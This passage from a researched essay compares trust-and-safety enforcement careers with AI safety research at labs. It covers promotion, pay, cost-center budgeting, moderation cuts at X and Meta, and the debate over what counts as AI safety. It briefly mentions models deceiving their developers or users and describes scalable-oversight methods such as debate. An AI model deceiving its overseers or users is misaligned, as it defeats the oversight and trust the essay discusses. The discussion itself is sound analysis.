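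By November 2026, Anthropic had removed the sentence about the shared title from its careers page, now called *Shape how AI meets the world*. For non-technical roles, it looks for clarity, judgment and interest in its mission. It describes its policy, operations and business teams as small and influential, and promises that new staff will "shape how we work, not just execute on a playbook". This is recruitment copy, but the opportunity is real. The first analyst to deal with a new kind of abuse can design the whole process for handling it, and that work may be easier to present for promotion than the thousandth case she handles under the process. Anthropic doesn't mention levels or promotion for these teams on the page.

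Employees who share a title can still differ in rank. Anthropic has advertised for a "Staff+ Software Engineer", and "staff" is a common name for a level above senior. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta, describes a similar arrangement in *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)* (2026). Every engineer there had the title "software engineer", but the company also had numbered levels, and Saxe left soon after reaching IC8. Anyone could propose anything, though how far a proposal got depended partly on the person's prestige, connections and level.

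Outside the company, the shared title can help junior people. In March 2026, Anthropic hired Peter Bailis, who had been a chief technology officer at the software company Workday, as a Member of Technical Staff. The news story *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role* calls the title one of the more prestigious in technology. Some of that prestige probably extends to junior engineers with the same title, while enforcement analysts get no such benefit.

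### What counts as an achievement

Google DeepMind asks for a PhD and a strong publication record in its job posting *Research Scientist, Information Quality*, and lists publishing in top conferences and journals among the duties. The role is close to trust and safety, since the researcher may work on detecting whether images and other media are authentic. Google's more senior posting, *Senior Research Scientist, Gemini Release Evaluations, DeepMind* (2026), requires two years of leading a research agenda. These are hiring requirements rather than promotion criteria.

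A trust-and-safety analyst's results are harder to interpret than a safety researcher's. Suppose an analyst finds a group of accounts using a chatbot for sextortion and writes a new rule to catch them. Flagged cases then fall from 400 a month to 100. The blackmailers may have given up, moved to another company's chatbot, or learned to word their requests so that the rule misses them. The drop would look the same whether the rule had succeeded, as in the first case, or failed, as in the last. The clearest test would be to leave some users unprotected for comparison, which no responsible lab would do.

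A safety researcher who makes a model less likely to agree with false statements can show the effect of her work more easily than a trust-and-safety analyst can. She can report, for example, that agreement on the same questions fell from 30 percent to 5 percent, a result that a reviewer can read and another researcher can try to reproduce. The improvement may not carry over outside the test, and she can't observe the catastrophe she ultimately hopes to prevent any more than the analyst can observe a prevented crime.

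At social media workshops that Blackwell ran, Stanford researcher Joseph Seering observed that takedowns are easier to count than the problems that preventive work has averted. Another participant, a designer at a game company, thought that almost nobody in the field had good measures of success, which made it hard to convince the rest of an organization. A third, a data scientist at Google, pointed out that people notice bad moderation decisions immediately, while the benefits of good ones build up slowly. People doing this work may therefore get the most attention when they make mistakes.

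### Launches and upkeep

Blackwell's most direct evidence about promotion comes from Facebook. She held six workshops over Zoom in June and July 2022, with four to seven people in each. The 33 participants listed the obstacles to moderating well, mapped the existing process, and then redesigned it as if money and technical limits didn't matter.

One participant, Anne Disabato, who had been a product manager at both Facebook and Twitter, said performance reviews at Facebook rewarded new features and large engineering projects over the essential routine work of moderation. Her example was working with the outsourcing sites that employed contracted reviewers, which took a lot of time and energy. People dropped such work because it didn't help them in reviews, and those who kept doing it generally weren't properly rewarded.

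This is one person's account of one company. Blackwell began by recruiting people she already knew, partly to protect them, which may have made their answers franker but makes the group less representative. Disabato was a product manager, not an analyst, so she was describing the incentives around operations work rather than her own experience of doing it.

Saxe offers some independent support from the engineering side of the same company, Meta. He recalls colleagues competing for the "most glamorous scope" in each new project to reach the next level. Meta measured nearly everything its employees did, and people improved their numbers even when these had little to do with the problem they were solving.

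Saxe's own career suggests that building a new content moderation system could advance an engineer at Meta, but didn't protect him for long once he no longer owned it. In his first year, he started Meta's project to use large language models for content moderation, and it grew into a whole organization. He then handed his part to colleagues, thinking that delegation was a virtue, and was left without an assignment. His manager began to hint that he might lose his job. An opening in the security organization saved his rating for the year.

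AI labs may have the same problem in a milder form. Each new model brings new kinds of abuse, so their T&S staff have plenty to invent. But someone still has to keep the review instructions current and check the contractors' decisions. If a lab promotes people mainly for inventing things, its ambitious analysts will try to hand that work to somebody else. It is unknown whether Anthropic or OpenAI promotes people this way.

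### Taking a reputation to the next employer

A researcher can still point to her published papers when she changes jobs. Anthropic tells applicants to put independent research, thoughtful blog posts and open-source contributions at the top of their résumés. A hiring manager can inspect all of these without calling the applicant's former employer. Some research stays confidential, so a researcher who has spent three years on unpublished work has a public record that understates her ability.

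An analyst's work is normally confidential. Her cases contain private messages, victims' names and details of how the filters work, so she can tell her next employer only that she investigated exploitation for four years and handled difficult cases well. Some T&S staff also have good reason to avoid the public credit that researchers want for their best work. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) analyzes T&S interviews in which people spoke of threats, harassment and doxxing. One interviewee said that most of her team, including her, worked under aliases.

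Experience in trust and safety does carry over, though. In the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Shulruff and Menking use interviews from June 2023 to July 2024 with 47 current or former T&S professionals. Thirteen had been content moderators, but none still was. Eleven had left operations roles, and three were in operations at the time. The group included 18 current directors, 12 managers and 13 people in policy roles, with some in more than one category.

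So an entry-level moderator can end up running a department, but Shulruff and Menking's sample doesn't show how often this happens. They recruited at events and through personal referrals, and concentrated on people in middle and senior positions, nearly three-quarters of whom had at least ten years' experience. Such a sample would mostly miss moderators who got stuck or gave up.

Location can also hold people back. An interviewee familiar with offices in India and elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region said the working day there overlapped by only three or four hours with that of the United States, where most of the leaders were. She thought staff in those offices had to work almost twice as hard for the same career opportunities. Labs that review urgent cases around the clock may create a similar disadvantage if they assign overnight reviews to one country and keep senior jobs in another.

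### Is trust and safety a profession?

In a footnote, Shulruff and Menking say that trust and safety arguably doesn't yet meet the requirements of a profession, because it has no required education, training or license. They add that the line between an occupation and a profession has blurred as the field has acquired an association, glossaries and university courses.

By the same test, AI safety research isn't a profession either. Nobody needs a license to do it, and Anthropic says that only about half its technical staff have PhDs and that plenty never went to college. But researchers do have outside judges. Universities award the PhDs, and anonymous reviewers decide which papers a conference accepts, so a candidate has evidence of her ability that her employer didn't produce. Analysts have had much less of this outside evidence, which probably matters more for their careers than a license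 would.

T&S institutions have started to fill the gap. TSPA, the field's professional association, came first. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* followed in 2021, and TSPA held its first TrustCon conference in 2022. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees mentioned the association's volunteer-written curriculum, book clubs and exchange of working methods as benefits. An analyst can now meet potential employers at a conference, learn terms that other companies use, and get advice from people outside her team.

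TSPA has also given its members better information for negotiating. More than 500 people in over 30 countries contributed to TSPA's *2024 T&S Professionals Global Compensation Report*, the first broad attempt to document pay and conditions in the field. A second survey closed in September 2026, and TSPA aims to run one every two years.

None of this is a credential yet. TSPA admits practitioners, people hoping to enter the field and outside researchers, so membership shows interest rather than skill. The journal helps analysts who have research they can publish, but they still can't publish confidential investigations.

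Privacy, a neighboring field, has gone further, with a professional association for privacy and AI governance, the IAPP, that issues its own certificates. Its *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, based on a survey of more than 1,600 people, found that holders of its AI governance certificate earned 26 percent more than people with no certificates. The certificate may explain only part of the difference, because ambitious people and generous employers are both more likely to pay for one. The IAPP also has an interest in the result.

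Shulruff and Menking argue that emotion is an asset in T&S work, and that good practitioners combine empathy with skepticism, notice their own biases and can explain one side's concerns to the other. They consider these skills the core of T&S expertise, but a certificate would have trouble testing them. *Trust & Safety*, an earlier project of Shulruff's, drew on just over 300 job postings and 15 interviews. It found that companies recruited people partly for their passion and caring, then placed them in corporate cultures that didn't value those qualities. If that holds at AI labs, a lab may hire an analyst for a skill that does little to get her promoted.

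Making T&S careers more formal also has drawbacks. One of the 47 interviewees expected the field to become more professional and feared that it would lose flexibility. People have entered T&S from social work, law, political science and the humanities, and requiring a qualification could exclude some people with these backgrounds.

### Can an analyst become a researcher?

The nearest step for most analysts is a technical enforcement job. One Trust and Safety Analyst role at Google deals with intimate images shared without consent. Google also has an Engineering Analyst role that covers these images, child abuse material and violent extremism, and involves designing new technical ways to fight the abuse. This second role is on a more technical path, which leads to posts such as Staff Engineering Analyst for generative AI.

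An analyst would need to learn to work with data. Google asks engineering analysts in its advertising business for two years' experience in data analysis or a related area. Another T&S job at Google involves writing tools in Python and SQL (a language for querying databases) and explaining technical work to non-technical teams. Someone who already searches large datasets for organized abuse could plausibly learn these skills on the job within a year or two, if her manager gives her time away from the queue. OpenAI's abuse investigator job is another route for analysts who like investigating.

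Research posts inside Safeguards are harder to reach. Anthropic's *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026) is a job on a new team that develops ways to detect misuse and strengthen the model's defenses. The engineer chooses projects, runs experiments and decides when an idea is ready for the teams that operate the live systems. Anthropic requires Python, some knowledge of how language models work, and a record of independently taking research from a vague problem to a concrete result. It prefers but does not require a background in trust and safety. The team plans to have about three researchers for every software engineer, and the advertisement mentions no positions for analysts.

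Nothing here formally excludes an analyst. Anthropic accepts research in "integrity", a common name for anti-abuse work, as well as in AI. But an analyst's ordinary duties rarely produce a research record. She has to do research before anyone will employ her to do it, which resembles the GitLab promotion rule except that the next level is in a different occupation. This post is also very senior, with a salary range reaching $850,000, so a junior research job would be a fairer test of whether analysts can move into research.

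Anthropic's enforcement analyst for safety evaluations probably has the best chance, since she already runs tests on new models. If she learned Python and designed a few evaluations that researchers came to rely on, she would have roughly the right kind of finished work to show. An analyst on a child-safety queue would have to do this largely in her spare time, after reading disturbing material all day.

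An employee who changes occupations might also face a different kind of interview. Anthropic uses live coding for technical roles and conversation for non-technical ones, but it doesn't say whether such an employee has to take the coding test. Labs could reduce the risk of switching with a trial period. GitLab's *Engineering Career Development* describes one for people moving between engineering and management, who spend four to six months in the new role before the change becomes permanent.

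People do move successfully between occupations at large technology companies. In Google's *Internal mobility*, Clee (2019) interviews an employee who went from managing product operations for YouTube advertising to being a product manager there. But she had come to Google as an MBA student, and companies tend to choose success stories for their blogs.

Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees usually moved into policy or management, and less often into product work. Only one reported a current or past engineering role. People who left trust and safety for engineering may have been harder to find, however, and none of the labs publishes figures on internal transfers. On this evidence, an analyst who wants to advance has a reasonable chance of becoming a technical investigator or running a trust and safety team, but a much smaller chance of becoming a safety researcher.

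## Is trust-and-safety work treated as a cost center?

An analyst who can't show which crimes she prevented has a weak case for promotion, and her department has a similarly weak case when it asks for money. A cost center is a part of a company, such as payroll or building security, that managers budget as an expense because they credit no revenue to it. Managers may value a cost center highly, but they tend to ask whether it could do the same work for less, which they rarely ask about a sales team that is beating its targets.

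In *Evaluating the Forces Shaping the Trust & Safety Industry* (2023), Eissfeldt and Mukherjee wrote that trust-and-safety (T&S) teams "are generally cost centers." At the time, Mukherjee headed T&S research at Google, and Eissfeldt headed T&S at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia. They were writing about internet platforms, and most of the other evidence comes from social media companies, so it is less clear that AI labs treat the work the same way.

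### How a function becomes a cost center

A company's accounts show the cost of T&S work every month in salaries, contractors' invoices and software bills. The benefit is often a fraud, a lawsuit or a customer's departure that didn't happen, which the accounts don't record. Eissfeldt and Mukherjee add that measures of users' trust rarely change over short periods and that users don't see preventive work, so a department can seldom trace a rise in trust to anything it did. T&S rules can also reduce revenue in ways that are easy to measure. If a new check makes it harder for advertisers to open accounts, the sales manager can count the ones who gave up.

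Executives judge the trust-and-safety department by what they can count, such as user reports handled or the share of decisions that software makes. Dividing the budget by the number of cases gives a cost per case, and a manager whose bosses watch that number will try to lower it.

Suppose a company sells $500 million of chatbot subscriptions a year. Criminals buy some of them with stolen cards, and the company has to refund the cards' owners. Its fraud team costs $4 million a year.

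| | Without the team (estimate) | With the team (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses | $10 million | $3 million |
| Cost of the team | $0 | $4 million |
| Total | $10 million | $7 million |

The company's accounts contain only the second column, so they show a $4 million team working on a $3 million problem, which looks like a bad bargain. If they included the first column, they would show that the team saves the company $3 million a year.

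Suppose an executive who has seen only the accounts cuts the team's budget by a quarter. The company saves $1 million, but fraud losses rise from $3 million to $5 million, leaving it $1 million worse off for the year. If refunds come out of the payments department's budget, the fraud manager has still met her target.

Cost per case can mislead too. A team that reviews 80,000 suspicious accounts for $4 million spends $50 on each. If it then builds a filter that stops the easy half of the fraud at sign-up, a smaller team can review the remaining 40,000 harder cases for $3.2 million. The company spends less and is just as well protected, but the cost per case rises to $80.

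The weak point in the team's defense is the estimate in the first column. The team pays for itself only if losses without it would have exceeded $7 million, or 1.4 percent of sales. Nobody can observe those losses without disbanding the team. The fraud manager is best placed to estimate them, but her budget depends on the answer, so a finance director could reasonably doubt her figure.

Fraud prevention is also the easiest trust-and-safety work to justify in a budget, because the company itself loses money to fraud. When an analyst stops a man from blackmailing a sixteen-year-old girl, most of the harm prevented would have fallen on the girl and her family, so even a perfect estimate of the company's own losses would leave it out.

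### Growth and cuts at social media companies

In early 2009, Del Harvey was handling spam and abuse at Twitter almost alone, according to Danielle Citron, a law professor whom Harvey asked for help. Citron was speaking in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (Jackson, 2025), a podcast on the history of the field. She dates the big increase in spending to around 2014, after the harassment campaign known as Gamergate and the theft of celebrities' nude photographs. Advertisers had begun to object to their ads running beside rape threats. Citron thinks market pressure was the main reason companies spent more, though she would like to believe that she and other advocates persuaded them.

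*The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) reports that by the middle of that decade, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of T&S employees and thousands of contractors. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who also appears on Jackson's podcast, recalls that around 2018 Facebook told every product team to set up its own integrity group. Eissfeldt and Mukherjee report that by 2020, Meta, YouTube and Twitter had a combined total of about 26,000 reviewers.

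Facebook's trust-and-safety cuts began before the widely publicized layoffs. Allen says that when the company reorganized its civic integrity team in early 2021, it told about half the members that it had no more integrity jobs for them. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, he cut its staff, including many people who dealt with hate speech and harassment, and other companies followed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, cut at least a third of Jigsaw, a unit that builds moderation tools, and Meta's main moderation contractor in Africa cut 200 jobs, according to PYMNTS. In early 2023, the job site Indeed had 70 percent fewer postings with "trust and safety" in the title than in January 2022.

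The cuts have continued. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) describes layoffs in Asia and Europe. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that software was already doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026, and that the company planned to replace 90 percent of its review staff. Meta employees told The Guardian in November that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their people, according to a passage quoted in Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026).

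These layoffs don't clearly show that executives treated trust and safety as a cost center to cut as soon as money got tight. As far as Allen can tell, the layoffs hit most departments about equally, except for Meta's user researchers and partnership teams. The Indeed figure doesn't settle the question without a comparison with other technology jobs, which were also disappearing at the time.

Automation is also ambiguous evidence, because a company may replace reviewers to make decisions cheaper or to make them better. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), employees complain that the new systems miss nuance, especially outside English, while Meta replies that its systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. Meta would presumably automate a profitable department too if it got similar results there.

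Citron gives a clearer example of cost-center thinking, though at second hand. The sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh and his colleagues at Facebook found that people often stopped misbehaving when the company explained what they had done wrong. By her account, Facebook's leaders said this was too expensive and didn't fund it, and Venkatesh later quit.

### The turn to compliance

Citron had advised Twitter, Facebook and other companies for years, and her co-author Ari Waldman had studied how technology companies put privacy law into practice. They argue that trust-and-safety work is changing in character rather than disappearing. At its best, it used to bring together rule writers, product designers and user researchers to make the whole service healthier. Increasingly, one department documents that the company has met its legal duties, above all under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

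Waldman calls the cost-center explanation of the cuts correct but incomplete, because it ignores how companies organize themselves. If four departments each control part of a team's budget, he says on the podcast, its manager has to beg four people for money, even if the company has plenty. Executives can also create many safety teams without giving any of them access to the people who make decisions.

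He takes his account of what happens next from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how companies apply discrimination law. In a technology company, lawyers turn a statute into a memo, product managers turn the memo into a plan, and engineers build what they think the plan requires. Each group reinterprets the requirement, so the company can end up with a procedure that satisfies its lawyers but doesn't protect anyone.

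*Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (Jackson, 2025) objects that recent harms on social media came from indifference to the consequences, not from too much attention to the rules. Jackson also thinks Citron and Waldman understate the role of politics, since companies invested in T&S largely because of public pressure and the threat of regulation. Practitioners seem fairly hopeful about regulation. The Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed its members, who work in the industry, and 84 percent wanted more regulation of social media.

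Regulation may ease the budget problem, because a finance director can estimate a fine in advance. The Digital Services Act allows penalties of up to 6 percent of a company's global revenue, according to Tech Policy Press' *The unbearably high cost of cutting trust safety corners*. The European Commission has already fined X €120 million under the act, according to Everest Group's *Trust and safety’s double squeeze*. Managers can therefore budget for trust-and-safety work as a way to avoid fines, but only where the law requires that work. A manager who depends on this argument will find it easier to hire someone to write transparency reports than someone to investigate a kind of abuse that no statute mentions.

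### Does trust and safety make money?

Many trust-and-safety practitioners reject the term "cost center." University of Washington researchers interviewed twenty practitioners for an April 2025 study, and *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025) quotes one who called the work "a profit enabler." Another argued that Coca-Cola won't advertise next to a white supremacist's post. If they are right, moderation keeps users and advertisers from leaving, but companies credit the resulting revenue to other departments.

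Practitioners believe that trust-and-safety (T&S) work benefits the business, but they have few measurements to support this. Eissfeldt and Mukherjee write that investing in T&S can improve users' engagement and loyalty, but they give no retention figures and concede that the field's usual metrics don't capture the effect on profit. Companies' decisions not to buy more moderation would suggest that it doesn't raise profits only if the companies knew what moderation earns them, and the fraud team's accounts show how they could fail to find out.

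X is the closest thing to an experiment in cutting trust-and-safety staff. According to Social Media Today's reading of the companies' transparency reports, X had one moderator for every 60,249 users in the European Union after the cuts, while Meta had one for every 17,600. X's advertising revenue fell from $4.5 billion in 2021, the year before Musk bought it, to $2.3 billion in 2023 and $1.73 billion in 2024, according to MediaPost.

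SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now X's owner, has confirmed part of the reason in its *S-1/A*, the financial disclosure it had to make before selling shares to the public. In it, SpaceX attributes a $595 million fall in advertising revenue in 2024 to the loss of advertising partners. The layoffs also saved less than they first appeared to. SpaceX recorded $487 million in restructuring charges in 2025 for its AI division, which includes X, and said the increase from 2024 came mainly from settling with former Twitter employees. These costs cover the whole 2022 workforce reduction, not just T&S.

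X's advertising revenue was about $2.7 billion lower in 2025 than in 2021. If weaker moderation caused even 8 percent of that fall, X lost about $216 million in annual revenue because of it. The T&S cuts would then have been a mistake in purely financial terms, even if they saved $200 million a year, which is a hypothetical and generous figure.

Nobody has isolated the effect of moderation from everything else Musk did. He publicly insulted advertisers, and X sued some that had stopped buying ads. He also reinstated accounts that Twitter had suspended, a policy change that even a fully staffed enforcement team would have had to carry out.

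X has argued in court that a reputation for hateful content costs it money. It sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had documented a rise in slurs on the platform, claiming that the group had cost X tens of millions of dollars by driving advertisers away. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. X blamed the reports rather than the content, but its argument still depended on advertisers caring about what appears beside their ads.

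In July 2025, Jackson thought X might have recovered because some advertisers were returning. X's advertising revenue rose by $116 million that year. It then fell from $870 million in the first half of 2025 to $710 million in the first half of 2026, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026). SpaceX blames a temporary disruption from moving to a new advertising system. Techdirt, a persistent critic of Musk, finds this unconvincing, partly because SpaceX's finance chief also credited the new system for a small recovery.

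Meta is a better example for the other side. It loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, and its share price then reached a record, as Jackson points out. A share price reflects far more than moderation, and investors may have been excited about Meta's plans for AI. Still, advertisers clearly didn't punish Meta as they had punished X. One plausible reason is that a brand can drop X without losing many sales, while many businesses depend on Facebook and Instagram for customers. The profit-enabler argument is probably strongest at companies whose customers can easily leave.

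### Where OpenAI and Anthropic put the work

AI labs can also lose business through abuse of their products. Several governments have been investigating xAI over sexually abusive images, and SpaceX, its parent company, warned investors that it might lose access to some markets as a result, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This doesn't show how a lab budgets for T&S. The labs don't publish those budgets, so the main evidence is where they place the work in the company.

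OpenAI has changed the department under which it lists trust-and-safety jobs several times. OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Analyst* (2025), a job advertisement from May 2025, placed T&S operations in the Support organization, which helps customers. By August, OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst* (2025) was listed under Go To Market, a common name for the part of a company that handles sales and customer care. Other listings have used User Operations, and by mid-2026 OpenAI was listing its advertising safety job under Trust & Safety. At Anthropic, Safeguards is its own department, and the data behind the company's job board shows no parent department above it.

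A T&S team inside Support may have to compete for money with the people who answer billing questions, under an executive who knows customer service better than abuse. It may also be judged by customer service standards. In the August 2025 job, OpenAI's analysts monitor the health of the operation through audits of case quality, response times, the accuracy of escalations and user satisfaction. These are sensible things to track, but none measures harm prevented, and correctly banning a fraudster is unlikely to improve user satisfaction. OpenAI's May advertisement for analysts also required skill at automating work with language models, as one would expect from a department under pressure to handle more cases per person.

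But a label on a job board is weak evidence. A recruiter may have chosen it from a menu, and it doesn't show who sets the team's budget or whether the head of T&S can take a disagreement to the chief executive. The move to a Trust & Safety heading could reflect a real promotion for the function or just a change in how the website groups jobs. If Waldman is right, even a separate department can lack influence. OpenAI also wasn't treating the analysts as cheap labor while they were still part of Support, since it offered them $180,000–$235,000 in May 2025.

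OpenAI has also moved toward compliance work. In August 2025, one of the five specialties it was hiring for was privacy and regulatory compliance, including the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act. Another was dealing with new and poorly understood risks, which goes beyond legal compliance.

OpenAI's advertising safety team, Monetization Trust & Safety Operations, comes closest to the idea of trust and safety as a profit enabler. OpenAI wants the team to help advertising grow in a way that is "safe, trusted, and sustainable." An analyst there prepares for new advertising products and markets and designs the process for enforcing the rules. Her manager can tell the finance director that without this work, advertisers would leave or a launch would be delayed, and can estimate how much money either would lose the company.

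This makes the team's budget easier to defend, but it also ties the budget to growth. Suppose a supplement company spends $5 million a year on misleading but legal advertisements. Banning the company protects users and costs OpenAI $5 million immediately, while any gain in trust comes later and is hard to measure. It is awkward for a team that has justified itself by the revenue it supports to recommend giving some up. Eissfeldt and Mukherjee observe that a platform funded by advertising has the strongest incentive to moderate when users and advertisers want the same standards, which is not the case for the supplement company and its customers.

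Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet had to choose what to cut, as social media companies did in late 2022, so it is harder to tell how they regard trust-and-safety work. Anthropic has been raising its analysts' advertised pay, and OpenAI has been creating new T&S teams, but Twitter was also adding people and money in 2014, and so was Facebook in 2018.

### Why alignment research may count as an investment

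Alignment research brings in no direct revenue either, but executives think of it as an investment because they expect it to produce something valuable later. Accounting rules alone don't explain this view, since American companies generally record both research spending and analysts' salaries as expenses in the year they incur them.

SpaceX reports that research and development spending in its AI division rose from $186 million in 2023 to about $5.1 billion in 2025, a year in which the division lost $6.4 billion from operations. Most of the 2025 increase went on computing, and the filing doesn't list safety research separately. The figures do show that a company can cut costs in one part of its business while accepting large losses in another, if it believes the second part is its future.

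A lab can treat some alignment research as product development, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The results are also reusable. A training method that stops a model from agreeing with false statements works in every conversation, and perhaps in the next model, whereas a reviewer has to handle each case separately. If the number of users doubles, the research need not cost more, but the number of flagged conversations will roughly double unless the filters improve.

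Anthropic's recruiting material hints that the company considers research more central than enforcement. Its advertisement for a cyber enforcement analyst explains what makes the company different by describing AI research as "big science" and listing earlier research projects, but has no similar passage about the history or methods of enforcement. The research passage looks like standard text that Anthropic adds to many advertisements, so it is weak evidence about this particular job.

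The investment argument is weaker for research on dangers that may never happen. If a safety researcher finds a way to stop a future model from deceiving its developers, the main benefit is again a loss that didn't occur, but this loss is far harder to estimate than card fraud. If labs judged her work the way they judge a fraud team's budget, it should be more vulnerable to cuts than an analyst's. A lab's leaders may keep funding it because they believe in the danger, or because they can't easily separate it from research that improves the product. Without published budgets, outsiders can't tell whether labs protect her work better than the analyst's.

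Some T&S work could also count as investment. When a lab trains a model on abuse that an analyst found, her work helps improve the model's later conversations. A lab could therefore charge part of her salary to the research budget, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it does.

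## Is harm prevention "real" AI safety?

People in and around the field disagree about whether moderation, enforcement against misuse and other work on present-day harms count as AI safety. If a lab's leaders think this work doesn't count, they have a reason, though not necessarily a good one, to give the staff who do it less money and attention. Executives who fund alignment research because they believe in the danger it addresses may also feel less strongly about banning fraudsters.

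### Who says it isn't?

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes people on both sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told him that AI extinction and AI bias "are different risks" and need different names. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent). He thought people worried about deepfakes should simply talk about deepfakes. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, called it "totally absurd" to confuse human extinction with the question of who appears in AI-generated pictures.

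Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the broad meaning came first. She said academics and T&S teams did the foundational work, and the UK's AI Safety Institute later tried to narrow the field to technical problems with future systems. Albergotti, by contrast, says a small group first used "AI safety" for catastrophic risks, and everyone else adopted the phrase later. Both may be right, because technology companies had "safety" teams long before ChatGPT, but few people called their work "AI safety".

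None of the three critics was talking about enforcement against criminals. Yudkowsky's example of a separate problem was banks making fair loans, and Solana's was image generators. These examples are weak evidence that either thinks an analyst who bans a blackmailer isn't doing safety work.

Most accounts of the dismissive view of T&S come from critics of that view. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term* that sympathetic outsiders have told him they felt dismissed by the AI safety community. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), David Sullivan, who heads the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group, discusses a similar attitude. He suggests that AI companies see less need for monitoring and enforcement because they expect to get things right from the start, but he doesn't name a company.

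Anonymous commenters are blunter. One who replied to Casper called concerns about AI bias "intellectually weak", and another said that the people building AI regard most near-term safety advocates as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". An Effective Altruism Forum post is titled *Public facing censorship is safety theater*. These criticisms, too, are aimed at bias research and restrictions on what chatbots will say. Yudkowsky thinks that most people who study AI bias have been scornful of extinction risk. No named safety researcher at a lab appears to have said publicly that T&S staff don't do real safety work, so it is hard to know how common that opinion is.

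### The case for a narrow definition

When an analyst misses a blackmailer, the harm to his victim may be terrible, but the company can still ban him, improve its filter and protect other people. If an AI system killed everyone or took permanent control, nobody could improve anything afterward, so researchers would have to solve that problem before seeing a full-scale example of it. This difference in kind is a good reason to have some people work only on preventing such catastrophes.

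Some of the technical problems also have no equivalent in moderation. A reviewer can usually understand a threatening message, even if she isn't sure which rule applies. But a person may be unable to tell whether a very capable model's long mathematical argument or computer program is any good. Finding ways to supervise such a model is called scalable oversight.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes one proposed method, debate, in which a model answers a question and a second system, often a copy of the first, challenges the answer. A supervisor decides who won the exchange, which may be easier than judging the original answer. To test a method like this, researchers pick a task at which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, and the expert then checks how well the supervisor did. Researchers hope that a method that passes will also work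 where no expert exists, but experience with flagged accounts would not show whether it does.

A broad label could also hide how few people do this research. Suppose a lab has 200 people in "safety", with 190 working on fraud, spam and child protection and ten on scalable oversight. If the lab closes the oversight team and hires twenty more reviewers, it can truthfully announce that its safety staff has grown from 200 to 210. Albergotti mentions that Google moved 90 percent of an AI ethics group into its T&S team. An outsider can't tell from that whether Google was strengthening the ethics work or winding it down.

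Albergotti favors a narrow label, partly for political reasons. He thinks that if the public comes to associate "AI safety" with arguments over chatbots' political correctness, work on preventing bioweapons will suffer too. Casper quotes a related worry from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people frustrated by overcautious chatbots might conclude that alignment is about "making AI systems inoffensive". Some have responded by giving the narrow problem its own name. A 2023 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organization, calls it "AI notkilleveryoneism".

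### The case for a broad definition

Large numbers of people are being hurt now. According to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 20 million reports in 2024. In 2023, a single viral meme caused the center's first day with a million reports, and the center coped only because software could group the copies together.

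Companies recognize known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, which works because the same few hundred thousand images have historically kept circulating. Image generators threaten this defense because a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. A million different images in a day could overwhelm a system that handled a million copies of one. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, complains in a talk, *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (2024), that regulators focus too much on long-term questions and too little on problems like this one, which almost everybody agrees are bad.

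Enforcement teams may also be the first to see that something has gone wrong. Researchers can test a model only for failures they have thought of, while millions of users try things no one at the lab imagined. Vykhrest (2025) argues from her experience at TikTok and elsewhere, in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, that the most devastating consequences are usually unanticipated, so companies need people watching for new patterns of harm. The experience enforcement teams gain should help with future systems too. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* expresses doubt that methods with no sign of working on today's models will work on later ones.

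The argument is weaker, though, when the model deceives the user, because there may be no suspicious account to flag and the user may never complain.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case for a broad definition. They propose that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the size of the harm. They point out that limiting the definition to future catastrophes would exclude much of what safety researchers already do, such as making current models harder to trick. They also think a narrow definition would let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

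They anticipate the objection that catastrophic risks would lose priority. Under their definition, work on these risks would no longer get priority automatically, but it would still get priority if it reduced harm more than the alternatives. This is logically correct, but it assumes that the field ranks projects on their merits. A lab might instead prefer work that prevents bad headlines next week. If so, a separate category for catastrophic risk would protect research that is hard to justify in the short term.

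Even this definition doesn't clearly cover enforcement analysts, because it applies to research projects. A study of why a filter misses sextortion would qualify, but reviewing the accounts the filter catches might not, even though it prevents harm more directly than most studies. One can reasonably say that analysts work on AI safety without doing AI safety research, just as nurses work in medicine without doing medical research.

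### Less important, less difficult or just different?

Someone who denies that T&S is real AI safety could mean that the work matters less, that it is easier, or that it is about something else, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

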